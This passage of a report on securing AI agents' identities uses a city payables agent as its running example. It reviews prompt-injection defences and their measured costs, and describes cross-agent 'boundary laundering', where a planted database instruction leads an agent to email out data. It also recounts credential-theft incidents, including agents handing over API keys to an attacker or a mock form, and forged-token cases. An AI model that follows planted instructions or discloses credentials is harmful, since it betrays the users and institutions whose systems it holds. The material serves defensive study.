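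CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered an agent system's completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

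Much of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file and adapt to its format, whereas CaMeL's planning model needs the format beforehand. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add each tool's output format to the tool's description before the system worked reasonably well. A request such as "do what the supplier's letter asks" is harder still, because the planning model can't read the letter.

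CaMeL also needs more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as much model input and 2.73 times as much output as an undefended agent on the median task. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), model output rose about 35-fold.

### Planted text that crosses between agents

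CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside email address, and the notification agent sent it there.

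The first two agents had followed their original programs. The coordinating agent put the database's text into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of agents where one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely include results in their instructions to others.

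Narrowing the notification agent's authority wouldn't necessarily have helped, because sending email was part of its job. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a solution called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions through one channel and data through another. The receiving agent's planning model can't see the data, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output. To have the checking agent examine invoice 1187, the payables agent would send the request through the instruction channel and the invoice text through the data channel.

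Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The second channel lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. All these tests used CaMeL without data policies, so they measured how well it protects the choice of actions, but not whether an attacker could change an amount or a payee within a permitted action.

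### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's design alone and check each tool call against a list of rules. A rule for invoice 1187 could be:

`allow prepare_payment if supplier = "S-302" and amount = 4200`

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical conditions, first determines whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. If they would, Progent requires approval; if they only narrow what is permitted, it applies them automatically. Planted text may lead the model to propose a rule for S-417, but Progent won't adopt it without approval.

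In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks and attacks, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had Progent automatically approve every change that loosened the rules. When a person reviewed these changes instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so an attentive reviewer would have few decisions to make.

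Later results are somewhat less favourable. When Ma and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defended agent, 7.7% succeeded against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed by up to seven percentage points. It can't stop an attack that only changes what the agent writes to its user. For example, a misled payables agent could report that it had paid invoice 1187 when it hadn't.

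### Separating the planner from the credentials

The AIMS draft bars the language model from accessing credentials, which protects the keys themselves. In a June reply to Yaron Sheffer's review of the draft, Bu (2026) recommended treating the model as an untrusted part of the agent. A separate component would hold the keys, accept only narrowly defined requests from the model, and be able to refuse them under its own policy.

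It is important that the signing component can also refuse requests. If it signs every request from the model, it keeps the key secret but does not prevent the payment to S-417.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of this type, using an invoice as an example. When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted gateway stores the original and gives the model a short summary and a reference number. The model can use the number to propose sending the invoice to an approver, but can't use it to open the original. A policy engine checks the complete proposal. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, then confirms that the policy engine approved exactly this request and that the approval is unused. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the executor does not send the email.

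On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the system reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%. The agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.1% without the defence. Ma and Schmid designed the system to withstand an attacker who fully controls the agent's software, as long as the gateway, data store, policy engine and executor remain sound. They don't claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted, and they list overly coarse policies as a remaining cause of failure. If the city's policy permits payment to any approved supplier, the policy engine will approve the payment to S-417 and the executor will carry it out exactly as approved.

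### Authorizing the mission

Access systems usually decide whether a particular request may proceed. Some identity specialists propose a further question, which is whether the whole task should still be running. They want institutions to authorize a mission, meaning a task with a stated purpose and an end. The institution would keep a record of the mission separate from any token:

```json
{
  "mission": "task-5521",
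  "purpose": "Pay invoice 1187",
  "authorized_by": "finance-officer-27",
  "permits": {
    "action": "payments.prepare",
    "supplier": "S-302",
    "amount": "4200.00",
    "maximum_uses": 1
  },
  "ends_when": ["payment_prepared", "invoice_disputed", "officer_cancels"],
  "latest_end": "2026-11-16T17:00:00Z",
  "status": "active"
}
```

The authorization server would check this record before issuing or renewing a token, and the ledger's decision point would check it before a payment. If the officer pays the invoice by hand, the mission ends and the payables agent can't get another token for it. The checking agent would lose its authority too, because its work belongs to the same mission. This addresses the "ghost execution" described earlier.

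Short-lived tokens alone don't have this effect, because an agent can keep renewing them if nobody has notified the authorization server that the task is over. The mission record gives the city one place to end the task, but a person or another system still has to update it. The ledger can automatically report a disputed invoice, but it can't detect that the officer has agreed by telephone to return the goods. The city also shouldn't let the agent's model extend the mission or change its limits, because planted text could then cause it to do so.

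An active mission also doesn't prevent prompt injection. The altered payment to S-417 would occur while the officer still wanted invoice 1187 paid, so a check on whether the task should still be running would pass. The limits under `permits` would block the payment, but a narrow grant contains the same limits.

The city could instead use a language model to check whether each action serves the stated purpose. This would cover unanticipated cases, but an attacker could try to mislead the second model as well. DRIFT, a defence that Ma and colleagues also tested, uses a model to check whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Attacks that adapted to DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often as fixed ones on all three models in their main comparison, although the highest success rate was only 9%.

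### Who writes the limits

Both proposals still require someone to translate the officer's words into enforceable limits. If a mission record contains only "pay invoice 1187", the ledger has nothing to compare with a payment. An executor separated from the planner can enforce "S-302, €4,200", but somebody has to supply those values. If a language model does so, it can make the kinds of errors that the limits are supposed to catch. In the task-to-scope experiments described earlier, models both granted unnecessary permissions and withheld necessary ones.

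Separating the planner from the executor partly addresses this objection. In CaMeL, the planning model translates the request before any outside text can reach it. An attacker who controls the invoice can't influence the translation, though the model can still misunderstand the officer. Progent's model reads outside text when it proposes changes, so its protection depends more on who approves wider rules. A mission record can help by collecting limits that would otherwise be spread over many tokens, so the officer can check them once.

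The objection is weakest for routine institutional work, because much of the translation already exists in databases. The city can use ordinary code instead of a language model to look up that invoice 1187 belongs to S-302 and that the purchase order is for €4,200, and then to write the grant. A developer has to build that lookup for each type of task, and the purchase order has to be correct, but the invoice's sender can't influence the result.

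The objection is much stronger for a request such as "sort out the supplier complaints". No record lists the correct actions, and the officer may not know them until someone has read the complaints. The city could let the agent read the complaints and suggest actions, then issue a narrow grant for each one the officer chooses. Progent and DRIFT do something similar on many open-ended tasks by permitting only tools that read data. In the main comparison by Ma and colleagues, at most 11% of attacks succeeded against either defence on any group of tasks. But such restrictions can also prevent legitimate work. Across all tasks, DRIFT reduced the share completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

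## When keys, tokens or the identity provider are compromised

A misled agent misuses credentials that still belong to it. A thief who copies a credential, or takes over the system that issues it, can act in the agent's name while the agent isn't even running. The ledger's identity checks then pass for requests that the payables agent never sent. How much the thief can do depends on what he holds:

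| What the attacker holds | Authority that follows | Safeguard that still works | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One access token | The token's permissions at one service until it expires | Proof of possession, expiry and the ledger's own limits | Cancel the token and review every request that used it |
| A refresh token | New access tokens under the same grant, often for months | Narrow scopes and a separate proof of the application's identity | Revoke the grant at the service that issued it |
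| The agent's private key | Whatever the agent may do in its own name until its certificate expires | Limits on the agent, and the need for a user's token to act for that user | Remove the agent's name from policies, then issue a new key |
| The agent's host | Every identity registered for that host, renewed until someone stops it | Restrictions on which identities the host may receive | Cut off the host, rebuild it and replace every secret it held |
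| The authority that signs workload certificates | Any agent's identity in the trust domain | User tokens from a separate authority, and services in other trust domains | Replace the signing key at every service and reissue all certificates |
| The identity provider or its token-signing key | Any employee or agent, with any permission | Records and approvals kept outside the provider | Replace the keys, then remove any account or permission the attacker added |

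The sample token for invoice 1187 is the mildest case. It lasts five minutes and works only at the ledger. If it is a bearer token, a thief could use it to read every invoice, but the city's policy would limit him to one payment of €4,200 to supplier S-302, which the city owes anyway. If the server has tied the token to the agent's key, he can do nothing with the copy.

### Stolen grants

A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that an application trades for new access tokens, so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. A thief who has one can keep renewing access for as long as the user's grant lasts. The authorization server can require the application to authenticate at each renewal, which makes a stolen refresh token useless on its own. But an attacker who breaks into the application's servers may find its client secret there too. Some servers also issue a new refresh token at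 each renewal and cancel the grant if anyone presents an old one, because two parties must then be using the same grant.

In 2025, attackers took tokens of both kinds from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, where companies keep client records. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens for a customer's data. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company traces the theft to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code. Intruders had access to that account between March and June, and later reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

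*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of Google's investigators. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Companies that had connected a chat agent to their client records could therefore have had keys to unrelated systems stolen, if someone had once pasted them into a support case.

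The investigators found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which had received genuine tokens for an application its customers had approved. The attackers deleted their export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still investigate what the attackers had taken.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Investigators at first believed the theft affected only the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, they confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. That would have been the safer assumption from the start, since the tokens were in the same environment.

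Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and the outlet reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact by September. The figure of 700 measures exposure rather than confirmed theft, and the count of 22 probably omits companies that were still investigating or preferred not to say.

Proof of possession would have protected these tokens only if Drift had kept the matching keys somewhere the attackers couldn't use them. Narrower grants would have been more dependable, because a chat agent that records new enquiries has little need to export a company's entire history of support cases.

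A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began with access that one employee had granted to an outside AI tool. The tool, a consumer workspace from Context AI, let agents act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All". Vercel wasn't a customer of Context AI, but Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access without involving an administrator.

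Context AI discovered an intrusion in March 2026, hired investigators, notified one customer and shut down the affected cloud environment. The company learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment could not cancel the tokens the intruder had copied, because Google decides whether a token for Google Workspace is valid.

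According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store passwords and API keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading it back later. This protection was optional, and customers had not applied it to the compromised variables.

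Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not protect them, because a stolen database password would still give access to the database. Customers had to replace each secret before deleting the project. Vercel reported all remediation complete on 16 October, almost six months after its first notice.

Composio, which connects agents to other companies' applications, suffered a wider breach in May 2026. Its customers are developers, whose own users authorise the connections. Composio (2026) says that the attacker first took control of an internal agentic tool that monitored its systems, then used the tool's access to reach automated repair systems, and eventually ran their own code where Composio executes tool calls. The tool's access to other systems made it useful to Composio but also a good starting point for an attacker.

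Composio lists 5,001 compromised connections to GitHub and about 40 to other services, though many of those 40 were its own test accounts. The attacker probably also reached a temporary store holding 5,241 of the API keys that developers use to call Composio. The company revoked all users' GitHub tokens, and within three days it began deleting every API key that customers had created before the evening of 22 May. Customers that hadn't replaced their keys before the deletions began lost service.

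Even so, Composio reported that it could not revoke some connections, which made up less than 5% of the total. Some providers refuse the request in certain cases, and most services that use API keys offer no way for an intermediary to revoke one. Composio asked more than 50 providers to find and revoke exposed credentials themselves. It also warned that deleting a connection in its own system might leave the token working at the provider.

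Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) explains that Hyperagent used Composio to connect its product to outside data. Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach included GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of Hyperagent's customers. Those customers may not have known that Composio held their tokens, in which case they would have had no reason to act on Composio's announcement.

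The city can prepare for this by recording which companies hold tokens for its systems and where an administrator can revoke each one. It should also require an administrator's approval before an employee gives an outside agent access to city accounts.

### Secrets taken from an agent

An attacker may also get a secret directly from an agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost an API key this way in March 2026. METR (2026) explains that a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine and meant to protect it with Google sign-in. A flaw in the application, which AI had largely written, silently disabled the sign-in check. The machine was open to the internet for several days, and an attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it.

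The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it. METR's evaluations also use models heavily and regularly produce spurious errors, so the extra traffic looked ordinary. Not all users could see on the dashboard when the service was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

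METR's separation of keys by sensitivity was the safeguard that did work. The researcher had no access to keys for unreleased models or to confidential data, so the stolen key gave access only to public models. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where it could, began monitoring for unusual use of keys, and introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, poses a similar risk on a larger scale because it can connect to many services. MITRE (2026) warns that an attacker who reads its configuration files can collect the credentials for every connected service. In January 2026, researchers showed that a malicious add-on for OpenClaw could run code on the user's computer, which would let it steal credentials.

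An agent may even hand over its credentials. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenClaw agent visited a mock website with a form that requested an email address. The agent submitted its whole credential store, including a password, an API key and a GitHub access token. Because the agent used an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety restrictions, and Okta sells identity products, the result doesn't indicate how often agents on mainstream models would do this. The result does support the AIMS draft's rule that the language model should have no access to credentials.

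IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* describes another of Okta's experiments, in which the user controlled an agent through the messaging service Telegram. The agent had full access to a computer, including the user's stored passwords. The scenario assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. Such an attacker doesn't need to steal the agent's key, because the agent receives his messages as the user's instructions. If the payables agent accepted orders by chat, the city would need to confirm important ones through a separate channel.

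A private key is more useful to a thief than an access token because its holder can request new tokens. With the payables agent's key and certificate, a thief could authenticate to the authorization server and obtain any token the agent may get in its own name, such as one for listing overdue invoices. To act for the finance officer, the thief would also need a token from her, because the token exchange requires evidence of both parties.

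SPIRE's one-hour certificates limit how long a copied key is useful. In the worst case, a thief copies the key as soon as SPIRE issues it and requests a five-minute access token just before the certificate expires, which gives him 65 minutes of access. The city can shorten this by removing the agent's name from the ledger's policy, but should find out how the key leaked before giving the agent another one.

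### A host that can renew

Short credential lifetimes help only when an attacker has copied a credential and cannot get the next one. An attacker who controls the agent's host can get the next one the same way the agent does. SPIRE's host component queries the operating system, which the attacker controls, to identify the process requesting a certificate. The attacker can make their own program appear to have the right user account and container image, or read the new key from the agent's memory. The server receives a normal renewal request from a registered machine and signs the certificate.

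The two situations have different upper limits:

`copied key: exposure ≤ remaining certificate life + token life`

`controlled host: exposure ≤ time until the city stops renewal + remaining certificate life + token life`

Suppose the city takes three days to discover the intrusion. With renewal every half-hour, the attacker obtains about 144 certificates in that time. After the city stops the renewals, his last certificate and token may work for another 65 minutes. Five-minute certificates would cut those 65 minutes to ten. That would shorten the attacker's access by 55 minutes out of more than three days, far less than faster detection would.

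A security chip doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine, since he can have the chip sign requests for as long as he keeps that control. The chip still helps end the attack, because disconnecting the machine also cuts off his access to the key.

The attacker's reach depends on which agents share the host, because SPIRE's server gives a host only the identities registered for it. If the payables agent and the checking agent run on the same machine, he can obtain both identities, and the division of duties between them no longer protects the city. If the personnel agent runs elsewhere, he can't get its certificate from this host. The city should therefore run an agent and the agent that checks its work on separate hosts.

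Recovery has to start with the host. METR's attacker had added his own login key to the cloud machine, so if METR had replaced only the stolen API key and left the machine running, he could have read the replacement. METR instead stopped the machine, preserved a copy for investigation, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. The city should likewise refuse the host's renewals, block its agents at the ledger and build a new host from a trusted image, since the attacker may have left other means of access that would remain after the malicious program was deleted.

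### Why a forged token passes

Every certificate in the city's trust domain depends on the authority's private signing key. A thief who copies that key can sign a certificate for `spiffe://city.example/finance/payables-agent` on his own laptop, without attestation. SPIRE's server has no record of the certificate because it didn't issue it. Copying the identity provider's token-signing key is worse, because the thief can sign tokens for people as well as programs. A thief who copies the root secret of a macaroon system can similarly forge any grant the system covers.

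A forged token of this kind passes a correct signature check. The check is a calculation with three inputs:

`verify(public key, token, signature) → true or false`

A signature check returns "true" whenever the matching private key produced the signature. Its inputs don't include who used the key or on which computer, so it gives the same result for the city's server and the thief. A stronger algorithm or a longer key wouldn't change this.

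A thief who has the authorization server's signing key can sign a token that names the finance officer as the subject, the payables agent as the actor and the ledger as the audience, with any scope he likes. When that token expires, he can sign another. He doesn't need to get past the password, passkey or consent screen, because the authorization server checks those before it signs a token, and he signs tokens himself.

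The ledger can detect the forgery only by checking information outside the token. It could have the authorization server search its own record of issued tokens for this token's identifier. If the server only repeated the signature check, it would approve the forgery. The ledger could also look for a matching grant or mission in a database that the thief can't write to.

### The stolen Microsoft key

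The best-documented case of forged tokens is the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. Storm-0558, an espionage group that the Board describes as affiliated with China, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. In May and June 2023, the group used the key to forge tokens for mailboxes at 22 organisations and for 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

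The key should not have worked for the State Department, because Microsoft used it for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and had separate keys for organisations. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that separation failed. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one list, which its mail systems started using in 2022. The software library that was meant to validate the keys checked only the signature, but the developers assumed it also checked whether each key was valid for that type of account.

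The key was also still valid after March 2021, when Microsoft had intended to retire it. Microsoft replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped doing so entirely that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. According to the Board, the key wouldn't have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued the manual replacements or finished automating them. A correct check on account types would have protected the organisations, but not the personal accounts for which the key was valid.

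The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. It had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft initially assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and didn't realise until 26 June that someone outside the company was signing tokens with a Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that Microsoft itself could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way its own systems generate them.

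Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft said the group had probably used an engineer's account to get a snapshot of a system's memory, which was created when the system crashed in 2021 and included the key. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this account, acknowledging that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It still thinks operational errors most likely let the key leave the secure signing environment. The Board regards the loss of a key as far more serious when the cause is unknown, since the company can't tell whether it has fixed the problem.

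Victims also had trouble recognising genuine warnings. In the first message that Congressman Don Bacon noticed, Microsoft asked him to change his password. He suspected fraud, ignored the link and changed the password directly. A new password couldn't have stopped the group, because it was using forged tokens, which work without a password. Other victims told the FBI that they had dismissed their notifications as possible spam.

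### The Entra actor-token flaw

An identity provider can also fail without losing a key. *One Token to rule them all*, published by a security researcher in September 2025, describes a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organisations. Each organisation has a separate directory, called a tenant. The researcher found that a token from his test tenant could have given him an administrator's powers in almost any other tenant.

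The flaw involved "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services used internally when one service acted for a user at another. Entra signed a token that identified the service. The service then placed that token inside a second, unsigned token that named the user, whereas in the token exchange described earlier, the authorization server signs the user's and actor's names together. Anyone who held a suitable actor token with a genuine Entra signature could therefore name any user, and an older directory interface didn't check that the user and the actor token came from the same tenant.

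Most of the usual safeguards were missing. An actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. Customers' access policies didn't apply to it, and no other setting available to them could have prevented the attack. Issuing or using a token left no log entry, and the older interface kept no record of who read data through it. Changes to a tenant usually appeared in its audit log, but under the name of the administrator the attacker was impersonating.

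The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft also stopped issuing actor tokens for that interface to applications using their own credentials, which limited the tokens to its internal services. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers can do little to confirm this, because an attacker who only read their directories would have left no trace.

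### Replacing a signing key

In a planned replacement, the city publishes a new public key, waits until every service has it, starts signing with the new private key and removes the old one after the last old credential expires. Both keys are valid for a time, so nothing stops working. After a theft, that overlap would give the thief more time. The city has to act in a different order:

1. It isolates the signing system and preserves a copy for investigators.
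2. It creates a new key on a machine that the attacker hasn't touched.
3. It gives every service the new public key, and makes each one reject the old key and clear any stored login that depended on it.
4. It attests every host and agent again and issues new certificates and tokens.
5. It searches for accounts, permissions, register entries and payments that the attacker may have created.

No agent can work between the third and fourth steps. The city can shorten this interruption by practising and automating the replacement. Fear of outages can make the eventual damage worse. Microsoft, for example, stopped replacing keys after one outage, which left an old key valid for two more years.

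To recover, Microsoft revoked the stolen signing key and cleared stored data that depended on it from other systems. It also fixed the faulty check and replaced its other signing keys using infrastructure it considered safer. Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to regain access to the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as evidence that the forged tokens no longer worked.

As a last step, which is easy to neglect, the city should compare its registers with a copy from before the intrusion and ask a person to justify each difference. An attacker who controlled the identity provider for a day could have created an ordinary account, approved an outside application or added a register entry for his own agent. These remain after the city replaces the key, and the new key will sign valid credentials for them.

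### Does central identity concentrate the risk?

Critics can argue that computing permission from a central identity increases the damage in the worst case. If a city runs 50 agents on 50 separate API keys, one stolen key might expose only what one agent can reach. If all 50 depend on one identity provider, a single theft can expose everything they reach. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings strongly support this argument. The Board writes that the holder of a valid signing key can give itself access to anything in that key's domain. In the 2023 case, the stolen key, combined with the faulty check, opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

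The argument is less convincing as a case for going back to separate keys, because those keys often end up together in someone else's store. Composio says that the compromised connections were about 0.3% of its active total, which implies that it held well over a million. The attackers in the Drift and Vercel cases also found many customers' secrets in one place. A central provider at least gives an institution one place to cancel access, whereas Composio had to ask dozens of companies for help. It is more useful to ask how to limit what an attacker gains from the provider.

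Institutions can make the signing key harder to copy by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing its key. Such a device could have kept Microsoft's key from leaving its signing environment, if operational errors did let it leave. An attacker who controlled the signing system could still have the module sign his own tokens. He would have to stay connected to do so, which would give the city more chances to notice him. But he could also have the module sign tokens dated for next month, so the city should replace the key even if he never had a copy.

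Separate trust domains limit what a thief can do with one stolen key. The researcher who found the Entra flaw thought it probably couldn't be used to cross from Microsoft's public cloud into its national clouds, because those use their own signing keys, though he had no account to test this with. The city could use one authority for its agents' certificates and another for tokens about people. If the ledger required a valid credential from each, a thief with one key couldn't forge a complete payment request. The systems that check credentials also have to enforce the separation. Microsoft had separate consumer and enterprise keys, but its mail system accepted both. No single administrator account should be able to change both authorities, because a thief who took over that account could then forge both credentials.

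For important actions, the strongest defense is a check at the service that uses information the identity provider doesn't control. The ledger can keep its own limits, supplier records and grants, and refuse any payment that conflicts with them, whatever the token contains. The city's final safeguard is the officer's approval, but she signs in to the ledger through the identity provider, so a thief with the provider's key could forge both the agent's request and the login needed to approve it. If she approves payments with a passkey that she registered directly with the ledger, the thief would also need her device. This adds work, because the finance department must verify her in person when she loses the device. That would be excessive for reading invoices but seems reasonable for releasing money.

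Decentralized identity would remove the provider that can sign for everyone. Each agent or institution controls its own key, so a thief has to steal them one at a time. But nobody can reset a lost key. While an administrator can check who an employee is and replace her forgotten password, someone who loses the only key behind a decentralized identifier can't prove that the identifier was ever his. Some systems let the holder change keys, but usually only with a signature from an existing one. A thief who has stolen that key could replace it first and lock out the owner.

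Holders can prepare for key loss by creating backup keys or naming several trusted parties who can jointly appoint a new key. Both measures bring back some of the risk that decentralization was meant to remove, since a thief can steal a backup and trusted parties can collude or make mistakes. The harm from losing a key depends on what the key protects. After its breach, Composio announced that customers would be able to hold their own encryption keys, and later listed this among the changes it had made. A customer that loses such a key may lose its stored tokens, but its users can reconnect their applications. An identifier that hundreds of suppliers already recognise is much harder to replace.

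The city could create a new identifier for its payables agent and sign a credential stating that it replaces the old one. Suppliers would accept the change because they trust the city's signature. The city's signing key would therefore be as attractive to a thief as the identity provider's key was.
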